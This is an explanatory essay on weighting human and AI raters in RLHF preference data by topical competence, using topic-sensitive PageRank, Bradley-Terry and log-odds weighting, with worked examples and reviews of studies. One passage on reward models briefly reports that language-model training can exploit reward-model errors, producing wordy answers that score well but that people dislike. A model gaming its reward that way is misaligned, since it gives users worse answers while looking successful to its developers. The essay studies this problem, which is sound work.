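# Weighting raters by topical competence in AI preference data: what topic-sensitive PageRank offers as a model and where it fails

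## Preference data and the people and models who supply it

Preference data shows which of two or more answers a rater judged best. Companies use this data to train and check the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rater may be a freelancer paid by the hour, a lawyer, a user who clicks on the better of two replies, or another language model.

Raters disagree, so whoever combines their judgements has to decide how much weight to give each rater. One approach, modelled on topic-sensitive PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages separately for each topic, is to give raters more weight on topics where they have proved competent. To judge this approach, it helps to know how raters' choices are used.

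### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. After this stage it writes fluently, but it also reproduces harmful or biased writing. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, human raters rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters have judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer uses the combined judgements to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

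Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. A training record like this holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. It does not show whether the rater knew who the president was or simply liked the longer, more careful reply.

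Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Turning the comparisons into scores takes a formula, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) began as a way to rank competitors in sports. Write a and b for the scores of answers A and B. Then:

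P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A two-point gap raises the chance to 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Fitting the reward model reverses this process, inferring scores from choices. For each record, the training procedure uses the current scores to compute the probability of the rater's choice, then assigns a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all records.

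Raters' mistakes pass through the reward model into the language model. The last step of training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier version, but training can still exploit the reward model's errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the typical results are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves, but they keep the Bradley-Terry assumption about how choices arise. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters because software can check the result, so preference data matters most where no such check exists.

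A preference is a judgement, not a fact like the solution to an equation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as made by people under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### How the standard fit turns many raters into one

The Bradley-Terry formula calculates the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another from the two answers' scores, with no term for who the rater is. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes every rater shares the same preference mechanism.

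If five raters compare the same two answers and four pick A, the best-fitting value for A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, because that gap gives A a predicted 80% chance of being chosen. The gap is the same whichever rater dissented. If the dissenter's choice counted w times, the best gap would be the logarithm of 4/w, and B would score higher than A once w passed 4. A real reward model fits thousands of prompts at once, so it would not produce exactly these figures, but the five choices would shift its scores in the same direction.

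Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured some of the information lost in this pooling. Raters in PRISM also score answers from 0 to 100, but some bunch their scores together, some spread them out, and some start from a higher baseline. Raj took a reward model trained on the pooled preferences and fitted a separate correction for each of 1,394 raters, pulling each correction towards the group average so that a rater with few records would not get an extreme one. The typical error in predicting a rater's own scores fell by 8.58% compared with a single correction for everyone. Knowing who the rater is therefore helps predict scores, but the gain came from accounting for how each person uses the scale. The reward model picked the preferred answer in a pair exactly as often as before, and the experiment did not test whether any rater was right.

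Statisticians have long had ways to account for differences in rater reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes CrowdBT, a variant of Bradley-Terry that reduces the influence of inconsistent raters by adding a reliability parameter for each rater. In a related version, which Liu and colleagues review, the gap between the two answers' scores is multiplied by a number specific to the rater. With a gap of one point, a rater whose number is 3 picks the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time, and a rater whose number is 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The most important limitation here, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that each rater has a single number for every kind of prompt, while the same person may be reliable on some kinds and much less so on others.

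### Who the raters are

Crowd workers still do much of the work. Anthropic says in the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives an idea of the conditions in this kind of job, drawing on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose work ranges well beyond comparing answers. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

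Developers have long tried to filter this workforce. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that OpenAI, when training GPT-3, selected raters who agreed with one another 76% of the time. Anthropic's researchers instead selected good writers, hypothesizing that they would also judge well, and saw 63% agreement. These figures are old, but the two companies were clearly making different guesses about what makes a good rater.

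Specialists cost more to hire than other data workers. Recruiters now offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that supply coders, bankers, journalists and legal experts to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Hiring specialists is already a crude form of weighting by topic, because a developer that sends legal questions only to lawyers gives everyone else a weight of zero on law.

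Users also supply judgements, mostly without pay and sometimes without much thought. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of the training corpus. It also says Anthropic may train on conversations when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees to share them. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks which is better. They presume that the choice is used to train a later reward model. A developer may know very little about such a user's expertise.

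Language models also serve as raters. In the simplest arrangement, a developer gives a model the prompt, two answers and a set of instructions, and records which answer it picks. The second stage of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, works this way. The model being trained writes two answers, an AI evaluator chooses between them using written principles, and the developer uses the choices to train a reward model or to train the language model directly.

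This practice has grown mainly because a model can judge far more answers than a human workforce, and much more cheaply. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. The practice has also spread to specialist subjects. In one project Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o marked medical answers as correct or incorrect, and those marks served as the training signal. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that the number of papers mentioning "LLM-as-a-judge" was growing exponentially.

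Gehrmann is less sure that the judging is always good. In a test on 7,793 summaries, a smaller model trained specifically to tell whether a summary was faithful to its article did so better than general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would do. Many systems still keep some human judgements as a reference point.

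The choice of raters limits what a reward model can learn, and so does the choice of answers they judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected answer is obviously bad. A reward model trained on it may learn to recognize poor formatting or when a refusal is appropriate, but learn nothing about subtle falsehoods. Specialists would probably disagree with other raters most about such falsehoods.

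### One panel and two questions

Suppose someone taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A is friendly and confident and says a few tablets will do no harm. Answer B warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. Four raters with no medical training prefer A, while the fifth, a doctor, prefers B. The standard fit puts A ahead by 1.39 points, and the language model learns to write more answers like A.

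The same five people then compare two answers to a freelancer's tax question about whether she can deduct the rent of a room that doubles as a guest bedroom. The doctor again disagrees with the other four, but this time nobody on the panel has any training in tax.

Suppose a doctor disagrees with four other raters on two questions, one about a drug and one about tax. If every rater counts once, the four prevail on both. If the doctor's judgement counts five times, the doctor prevails on both, even though the doctor's expertise doesn't cover tax. Weighting each rater by topic could let the doctor prevail on the drug question and the four on the tax question. But someone would have to decide where one topic ends and the next begins, which is not always obvious. The question of whether a prescription is tax-deductible, for example, belongs to both.

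### What a weight might stand for

"The doctor should count for more" could mean several things, and each would need different evidence.

It could be a statement about tested accuracy. A developer could give the doctor a hundred medical comparisons, with correct answers or reference judgements from a source independent of the raters being tested, and count how many the doctor gets right. That share is the doctor's topical competence in medicine, and the developer can turn it into a weight, for example by taking the logarithm of the odds of being right. This fits what Coyne calls the evidence model, in which a rater's judgement is a reason to believe something about the answer. Developers do test raters against "gold" labels, but as Coyne observes, labels that the designers wrote themselves measure whether a rater agrees with the designers. That is the right test if raters are only there to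 extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, but it measures accuracy only as far as the designers are right.

A rater's weight could also reflect how much other raters respect their judgement. The four non-specialists might say they would defer to the doctor about drugs, or other doctors might vouch for this one. A large practical advantage is that this requires no answer key. PageRank uses similar information, since it ranks a page by the links it receives from other pages. Respect is different from agreement, because the four may think highly of the doctor's medical judgement and still have picked the other answer.

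The third possibility is a right to be represented. On Coyne's authority model, raters count because they are a random or representative sample of the people the system will affect, provided the developer has consented to be bound by them to some degree. A rater's score on a medical test then has no bearing on that rater's weight, but belonging to a group underrepresented in the sample might. Agreement between raters looks like a sign of quality when they are all trying to identify the same fact, but here there is no reason to expect or select for it, because a varied population will give varied answers.

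A single click can involve all of this. Whether warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together is a question of fact, but how blunt the warning should be depends at least partly on what people want from a chatbot. Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions and treating each according to the role raters play in it. For the warfarin answers, a developer would ask the five raters which advice is correct, then ask separately which wording they prefer.

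## How topic-sensitive PageRank works and how its parts map onto raters

A developer who wants the doctor's ratings to count for more on questions about drugs but not about tax needs separate weights for each topic. Search engines had a similar problem around 2000, because a page with links from all over the web could rank near the top for queries on which it had no authority. To address this, Haveliwala (2002), in *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, computed 16 rankings of the web instead of one, each for a different topic. His method changes one term in the PageRank equation.

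### The random surfer

PageRank goes back to *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), by Lawrence Page, Sergey Brin and colleagues at Stanford. PageRank treats a link as an endorsement. A link from page u to page v adds to v's importance, and it adds more if u is itself important. A page divides its importance equally among its links, so a page with importance 0.3 and three links passes on 0.1 through each.

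Every page's importance depends on that of other pages, but the idea of a random surfer gives this seemingly circular definition a concrete meaning. The surfer keeps clicking a random link on each page they reach, and a page's importance is the share of time they spend there in the long run. To compute it, a search engine gives every page the same starting score, passes the scores along the links, and repeats this until the scores settle.

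A surfer who only clicks can get stuck in a group of pages that link to one another and nowhere else. PageRank avoids this through teleportation: at each step there is a chance a that the surfer ignores the links and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. Let M be a table with one column for each page. If page j has N links, its column holds 1/N in the row of every page it links to and 0 in the other rows. The list of scores, r, then satisfies

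r = (1 − a)Mr + ap

where p gives each of the n pages an equal share, 1/n. The first term is the importance that reaches a page through links, and the second is what reaches it through jumps. The jumps also ensure that only one set of scores solves the equation.

### One ranking for each topic

Haveliwala replaced p with a list v that sends every jump to a page on the chosen topic:

r = (1 − a)Mr + av

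If the topic has 1,000 seed pages, v gives each of them 1/1,000 and every other page 0. The seeds came from the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites that volunteer editors had sorted into 16 top-level categories such as Arts, Health and Sports. Haveliwala worked with a copy of about 120 million web pages from January 2001, which included about 280,000 of the pages in the directory. So only about one page in 430 was a seed for any topic, and every other page got its importance through links.

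The link table M is the same in all 16 rankings, so a surfer in the Health ranking who lands on a news site is as likely to click through to the football results as to the medical column. Health pages still rank well there because pages tend to link to others on the same broad subject and the surfer keeps restarting among Health pages. Haveliwala's slides on *Topic-Sensitive PageRank* loosely describe the method as using only the links of pages relevant to the query's topic, but the equation contains no such filter. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) points out that the algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a link that A gives B in a medical context from one given in a coding context.

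Haveliwala set a at 0.25 after inspecting results for several queries. At a = 1, the surfer never follows a link and the seeds share all the importance equally. As a approaches 0, the choice of seeds stops mattering. Between these extremes, changing a affected the rankings less than changing the topic did. When Haveliwala lowered a from 0.25 to 0.05, the top 20 results for a query still overlapped by 57% to 78% on average, depending on the topic, while the rankings for the two most similar topics overlapped by only 18%.

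### A web of three pages

Take a web with a medical page A, a tax page B and a news site C. A links to C, B links to C, and C links to both. For the medical ranking, A is the only seed and a is 0.25. The equation then becomes three small ones:

A = 0.75 × C/2 + 0.25

B = 0.75 × C/2

C = 0.75 × (A + B)

Since the scores add up to 1, the last line becomes C = 0.75 × (1 − C), so C = 0.429. The other two lines then give A = 0.411 and B = 0.161.

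The news site (C) outranks the medical page (A) on medicine, even though every jump lands on A. This is because C receives everything that A and B pass on, while A receives only half of what C passes on, plus the jumps. The tax page (B) supplies 0.121 of C's score of 0.429, though its link to C may have nothing to do with medicine.

If the medical ranking left out the links between C and B, A would score 0.571, C would stay at 0.429 and B would drop to 0. A would also overtake C if a were slightly larger, above about 0.27. The order of the top two therefore depends on the value of a, which Haveliwala chose by eye, although he found the rankings fairly stable on the real web.

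C's high score may be right, since C could be an excellent source on medicine that no editor had listed yet. Finding such pages is much of the reason for following links. But C could also score highly because it is popular in general, and the algorithm can't distinguish between the two cases.

### Queries that belong to several topics

The search engine must now combine each page's 16 scores into one. Haveliwala's classifier compares the query's words with those on the pages in each Open Directory category to estimate the probability that the query belongs to each topic. For "bicycling" it gave Sports 0.52, Regional 0.13 and Health 0.07. A page's final score is the average of its topic scores, weighted by these probabilities. In his experiments, he used only the three most likely topics for each query.

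The classifier can get short queries wrong. It ranked Sports as the most likely topic for "san francisco", with a probability of 0.27, and Computers for "architecture", with 0.26. Haveliwala showed that context helps, using the word "blues". When the user highlighted it on a page about guitar music, the classifier ranked Arts first, and on a page about postnatal depression, it ranked Health first.

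Averaging the finished rankings might seem like a crude shortcut, but it gives exactly the same result as running PageRank once with a mixture of seeds. Take two topics with rankings r₁ and r₂, seed lists v₁ and v₂, and weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Each ranking satisfies its own equation, so

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = w₁[(1 − a)Mr₁ + av₁] + w₂[(1 − a)Mr₂ + av₂]

= (1 − a)M(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) + a(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂)

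The second line is the PageRank equation with the averaged ranking in place of r and the averaged seeds in place of v. Only one ranking solves that equation, so the averaged ranking must be the PageRank for the averaged seeds.

This holds for the three pages. With B as the seed for tax, the tax scores are A 0.161, B 0.411 and C 0.429. For a query that is 60% medicine and 40% tax, the weighted average of the medicine and tax scores is A 0.311, B 0.261 and C 0.429. A surfer whose jumps land on A 60% of the time and on B 40% produces the same three scores.

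A search engine can therefore compute 16 rankings in advance and blend them in any proportions when a query arrives. The proof requires M to be the same for every topic so that it can be factored out. If links were sorted by topic, M would differ between topics and the rankings could no longer be blended this way.

### How well it worked for search

Haveliwala tested the method on 5 volunteers and 10 queries. For each query, the volunteers saw two lists of ten results, one from plain PageRank and one from the topical version, without knowing how either was made. A majority preferred the topical list on 8 of the 10 queries. A majority preferred the plain list on "hiv", and neither list had a majority on "shakespeare". The volunteers also marked the results they thought relevant, and a result counted as relevant if at least three volunteers marked it. The longer journal version of *Topic-Sensitive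 PageRank* reports that, by this measure, 51% of the topical results were relevant on average, against 28% for plain PageRank.

The study was very small, and plain PageRank was a weak baseline. Both rankings included only pages that contained the query words, but neither considered how well the text matched beyond that. For "blues", the top five results from plain PageRank included the official site of Major League Baseball. A real search engine would also score the text, which might remove many of the same bad results without topic-sensitive PageRank.

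Haveliwala's slides mention a follow-up that added text scoring. Both kinds of list then contained more relevant results, and the volunteers still preferred the topic-sensitive ones. The slides give no figures, so it's unclear how much of the advantage remained.

An independent test suggests it may have been little. Nie, Davison and Qi (2006), in *Topical Link Analysis for Web Search*, ran 50 queries on about 1.05 million pages from US government sites and combined each method with text scoring. The table shows the share of the top ten results that were relevant, with each method tuned for its best performance.

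| Method | Relevant results in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Text scoring alone | 11.8% |
| With plain PageRank | 13.4% |
| With topic-sensitive PageRank | 13.6% |
| With importance sorted by topic as it passes along links | 14.8% |

The last method, which Nie and colleagues devised, scores a page's importance separately for each topic. Its lead over topic-sensitive PageRank was small enough that it could be due to chance. They also tried multiplying each page's plain PageRank by the share of its text on the topic, and this did as well as topic-sensitive PageRank, at 13.6%. A developer could try the same with raters by multiplying each rater's overall weight by some measure of how well the rater knows the topic.

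The gains also depend on the topic. *Utility Analysis for Topically Biased PageRank* (Kohlschütter, Chirita and Nejdl, 2007) tested five queries on each of about 100 Open Directory categories, from broad ones like Business to narrow ones like silk fabrics, using rankings that included text scoring. Some categories with many seed pages brought large improvements, while others brought minimal ones. Results generally improved as the categories narrowed, down to the fifth level of the directory, then dropped sharply because the narrowest categories had too few pages and links. The three judges accepted a page only if it fitted the category as well as the query, which favours rankings biased towards that category. Still, the drop is a warning against dividing medicine into dozens of specialities with two or three tested raters in each.

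### From pages to raters

Most parts of the algorithm have a counterpart in preference data.

| Web search | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Page | Rater |
| Open Directory category | Topic, such as medicine or tax |
| Seed pages | Raters who have passed a test on the topic |
| Query classifier | Prompt classifier |
| A page's score for a query | A rater's weight on a prompt |
| Link from one page to another | No counterpart in ordinary human preference data |

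The prompt classifier is probably the easiest part to carry over, because prompts are often longer than search queries and earlier messages in the conversation provide context, like the context that settled the meaning of "blues". The proof about mixtures also carries over. If a classifier scores a question about deducting the cost of a prescription as 60% medicine and 40% tax, the developer can blend each rater's medical and tax weights in those proportions, without finding people tested on both subjects together.

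The value of *a* determines how closely the weights follow the test results. When *a* is near 1, nearly all the weight stays with the tested experts. When *a* is lower, more of it flows to the people those experts endorse, and to the people they endorse in turn. If A, B and C were raters, C would have the largest weight on medicine without having taken the medical test.

### Raters judge answers, not one another

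A web page can both give and receive links. When a human rater chooses between two answers, the choice links the rater to an answer. Answers have no outgoing links, so a dataset of a million such choices may contain no links between raters.

In the journal version, Haveliwala handles web pages without links by making the surfer jump every time. In this data no rater has links, so the surfer would only jump, and r would equal v. Every tested expert would get the same weight and everyone else would get zero, the same result a developer could get from a list of the experts. To add anything to such a list, the algorithm needs a substitute for links, and the choice of substitute matters a great deal.

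One candidate is test results. *Measuring the Expertise of Workers for Crowdsourcing Applications* (2019) describes a method for people who rate sound quality. The method includes recordings whose correct order of quality is known, compares each worker's ordering with it, and excludes workers whose expertise score is too low. A developer can use the scores to decide whom to trust, but they connect each rater to an answer key and not to other raters, so in the equation they belong in v. According to the textbook section *Topic-specific PageRank*, the jumps don't have to be uniform, so raters who did better on the test could receive more of them, though raters who haven't taken it would still get nothing.

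*OpinionRank* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) links raters by treating agreement as a soft recommendation, because two people who often give the same label would presumably recommend each other at least some of the time. For every pair of raters, it computes the share of items on which the two agreed. It then converts each rater's shares into probabilities, with a formula that gives higher shares more probability but leaves none at zero. A surfer moves from rater to rater according to these probabilities, and each rater's weight is the proportion of time the surfer spends with them in the long run.

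After two questions on which only the doctor dissented, OpinionRank gives the doctor a weight of 0.12 and each of the other four 0.22. Adding jumps to the doctor as the only medical seed, with a = 0.25, raises the doctor's weight to 0.41, but the other four have a combined weight of 0.59 and still outvote the doctor on warfarin.

Two questions are far too few for real use. Dawson and Polikar also assume that raters are better than chance on average. In simulations where that assumption held, their method clearly beat majority voting and passed 99% accuracy as the number of raters grew. Agreement is therefore a reasonable guide when most people are right more often than not, but a poor one on questions where specialists are right and most other people share a mistake, which are the questions that make a developer want topical weights.

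Recent work on AI models as raters uses a related idea without building a network. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a reliability number, much as CrowdBT does for each rater, and estimates it from the models' comparisons alone. Models with high numbers also tended to avoid contradictions such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) takes a similar approach and also gives each judge a single number across all domains. A developer could fit the numbers separately for each topic, though each fit would then use less data.

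Raters' judgements of each other are the closest equivalent to a real link. Suppose each of the four non-specialists names the doctor as the person they would defer to, and the doctor names all four of them equally. With the doctor as the medical seed and a again at 0.25, the doctor's weight is 0.57 and the others share 0.43, so the doctor outweighs the other four combined on warfarin.

Topic-sensitive PageRank needs at least one seed, and the panel has no tested expert on tax. Falling back on plain PageRank, with jumps to all five raters equally, gives the doctor a weight of 0.46 and each of the others 0.14. The other four together outweigh the doctor, but the doctor still has more than three times the weight of anyone else on a subject outside medicine. This happens because the others were thinking of drugs when they named the doctor, and the same M is used for tax. Asking them separately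 about each topic would fix this, but it would require a separate M for each topic, and the exact blending rule would no longer hold.

Human raters would have to make these judgements as an extra task. Models can make them in the ordinary work of answering and judging, since a model that judges answers can also write them. *EigenBench* (2025) has models judge one another's responses and summarises the results in a trust matrix, in which each row shows how one judge divides its trust among all the models. It then uses EigenTrust, a relative of PageRank, to turn the matrix into a score for each model. The paper explains the scores with a process similar to the random surfer. If each judge chose the model whose answer it liked best to be the next judge, a model's score would be the share of time it spent as judge.

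Seliuchenko's TrustFlow ranks software agents using another kind of link, the calls they make to one another for help. One version builds a separate table of links for each field, so a call for medical help counts mostly towards medicine. This fixes the fault in Haveliwala's method but needs plenty of data. Seliuchenko's test had 50 agents in 8 fields and began with 70 interactions whose content was available, or fewer than nine per field on average. With another version, increasing the number of interactions from 70 to 156 raised the share of suitable agents among the top five from 68% to 78%. Seliuchenko found that the amount of data mattered more than any other design choice.

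### Seeds chosen by subject

An Open Directory editor who listed a page under Health was judging its topic, and a page selling a worthless arthritis cure would also fit that topic. Haveliwala's slides describe the seeds as "by definition important pages", and no later step in the calculation checks whether they are important.

Haveliwala's main worry about the directory was that hostile editors might list pages to promote them. He proposed training a classifier on the directory and using it to spread the jumps over the whole web, with more going to pages whose text resembled the topic. This would weaken any single editor's influence, but it would not make the seeds more accurate, because a page full of medical errors can use the same vocabulary as a correct one.

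The experiments leave the same question open. Haveliwala's volunteers judged whether pages were relevant, not whether they were correct, and the tests by Nie and colleagues and by Kohlschütter and colleagues also measured relevance. Seliuchenko's test counted an agent as suitable if its assigned field matched the query, regardless of how well it did its job. The modest gains in these studies are evidence that topical seeds help find pages and agents on the right subject, but they provide little evidence about whether similar seeds would find raters who make correct judgements.

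Developers can easily make the same substitution with people. For *ExpertQA* (2023), a dataset of specialist questions and judgements of AI answers to them, researchers recruited 484 participants from 26 countries. To qualify as an expert, a participant needed formal education and at least three years of work in the field. These credentials are better evidence than a directory listing, since someone has presumably examined the people who hold them. But they don't measure how often a person picks the better of two answers, and a seed list based on them would give a careless specialist the same share of the jumps as a careful one.

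A badly chosen seed also affects the weights of other raters. In the three-page example, the surfer reaches B and C only after jumping to A. If A were a rater with the right degree but poor judgement, the medical weights of B and C would depend on that poor judgement.

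## The case for weighting raters by tested competence on each topic

A degree doesn't show how often someone picks the better of two answers, so one view is that developers should test raters on each topic and weight them by the results. On this view, a judgement is evidence about which answer is correct, and should count more when the rater is more reliable on that topic. Similarly, a doctor who gets conflicting results from two tests for an infection trusts the one that gives fewer false results for that infection, regardless of how well either detects other diseases.

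Giving every rater's vote equal weight can lead to avoidable mistakes when some raters are much more accurate than others.

### From accuracy to weight

Suppose one of two answers, A or B, is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A rater picks the correct answer with probability p, whichever it is. If the rater picks A, the odds that A is correct become p/(1 − p). For a rater who is right 90% of the time, those odds are 9 to 1.

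Now add more raters, and assume their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, a vote for A from rater i multiplies the odds by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds that A is correct) = (sum of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) for raters who chose A) − (the same sum for raters who chose B)

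If raters' errors are independent and the developer knows each rater's accuracy, p, each vote should count ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds weight. The answer with the larger total weight is then more likely to be correct, and no other way of combining the votes gets more questions right on average.

| Share of judgements that are correct | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
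| 65% | 0.62 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

When every rater has the same accuracy above 50%, the weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote. A rater who is right half the time has zero weight. Below 50% the weight is negative, so if someone is usually wrong about drugs, their vote for A is evidence for B.

### A specialist against generalists

A specialist who is right 90% of the time on medicine has a weight of 2.20, and a generalist who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. Three generalists together weigh 1.86 and four weigh 2.48, so the specialist outvotes three but not four. The specialist's answer has a 58% chance of being correct when three generalists oppose it and a 43% chance when four do.

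The doctor in the warfarin example faced four other raters and, with these accuracies, would narrowly lose. The doctor would win if the others were right less than about 63% of the time on drug questions. A developer has to test the generalists as carefully as the specialist, because a couple of percentage points in their accuracy can change the result.

If the same specialist is right only 60% of the time on tax, their weight there falls to 0.41, and a single generalist who is right 65% of the time outvotes them. One overall weight, based on the specialist's average accuracy of 75%, would be 1.10, which is half of what it should be on medicine and more than double what it should be on tax.

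The gain over equal votes can be large. With one specialist and four generalists judging medical answers, a majority vote is right 84.2% of the time, and log-odds weighting raises that to 90.4%.

### Prompts that could belong to either topic

Averaging the PageRank scores for two topics gives the exact score for an equal mix of them, but averaging log-odds weights doesn't give the correct weight. Suppose a classifier gives a prompt an equal chance of being about medicine or tax. Averaging the specialist's two weights gives (2.20 + 0.41)/2 = 1.30. But the specialist's chance of being right on this prompt is the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.10.

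The shortcut overstates the weight because log-odds rise faster and faster as accuracy approaches 100%, so the specialist's high score on medicine inflates the average. Suppose two generalists, each right 65% of the time on both topics, disagree with the specialist. Their combined weight is 1.24, so the specialist would outvote them with a weight of 1.30 but lose with the correct weight of 1.10.

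The remedy is to average the accuracies before taking the logarithm. If several raters' accuracies differ between the topics, the developer should calculate the probability of the whole set of votes under each topic and average those probabilities, because the raters' chances of being right rise and fall together. Neither calculation is difficult, but a developer who stores only a finished weight for each topic, as Haveliwala stored finished rankings, has discarded the accuracies needed for both.

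### The expertise problem

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early statement of this view for preference learning. They started from the version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each rater a reliability number, β. When two answers' scores differ by d points, the rater's log-odds of picking the better one are βd. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on the query as well as the rater, so that one person can be reliable on some comparisons and unreliable on others.

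They tested the idea on simulated machines that learn how to move using comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. The four raters were programs, each of which judged one region of behaviour reliably and became less reliable further from it. A simulated walker finished with an average reward of 259 when the learning algorithm picked a rater at random for each comparison, and 890 when it picked the most expert rater each time. On a second task, balancing a pole, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but this is weaker evidence because the results varied so much over five runs.

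The algorithm was given information about which raters were expert, so the experiment shows how much a developer could gain from perfect knowledge of each rater's competence in a setting designed so that competence varies sharply. It gives no evidence that a developer could get this knowledge, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman say it isn't directly available for real people.

Some comparisons fell outside every rater's expertise, like the tax question put to a panel with no training in tax. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by asking about pairs of similar clips. This raised the walker's reward to 950 but lowered the reward for balancing the pole to 580, possibly because similar clips gave the algorithm less information.

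Later work moved away from always asking the most expert rater. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) picks the rater whose choice should teach the reward model most. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost of asking each rater and a way to estimate reliability. It also explains why a worse rater can be more useful. A near-perfect rater prefers the better answer almost every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. A rater with a β of 1 prefers it 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 95% of the time when it is three, so repeated choices from this rater reveal the size of the gap. Log-odds weights are the best way to find out which answer is correct, but a reward model also has to learn how much better that answer is.

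In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, an algorithm that chose which rater to ask earned more reward than one that was given a random rater. But each rater's reliability was a single number that applied to every subject, so the simulations left out the topical part of the original problem.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) brought it back in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sorted the raters in PRISM into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and estimated a separate β for each group on each topic. Their algorithm then chose 5,000 comparisons to learn from. To test the resulting reward model, they had it pick the best of two to four answers to each question, then looked up the score out of 100 that people had given that answer.

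| What the algorithm chose | Choosing 50 comparisons at a time | Choosing 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random raters and prompts) | 68.71 | 69.27 |
| Raters only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Prompts only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Both | 69.74 | 69.78 |

Choosing raters by topic helped a little in one setting and hurt slightly in the other. Choosing raters and prompts together did best in both, beating random choice by a point or less. The estimates of β came from how well each group's choices fitted a shared set of scores, so a group with unusual tastes would look incompetent. The experiment is therefore only a partial test of weighting by competence, and its gains are tiny compared with those of the simulated walker.

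Other recent methods use one reliability number per rater and ignore topics. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying the training penalty from each rater's records by that rater's reliability, measured by how consistent their answers are. *REALM* (2026) learns reliability during training without an answer key. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also uses no answer key, and tests its method on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. With one small model, the win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With another, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though scores on other benchmarks improved. The method also drops probable ties and gives more influence to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, so the gains don't come from better rater weights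 alone.

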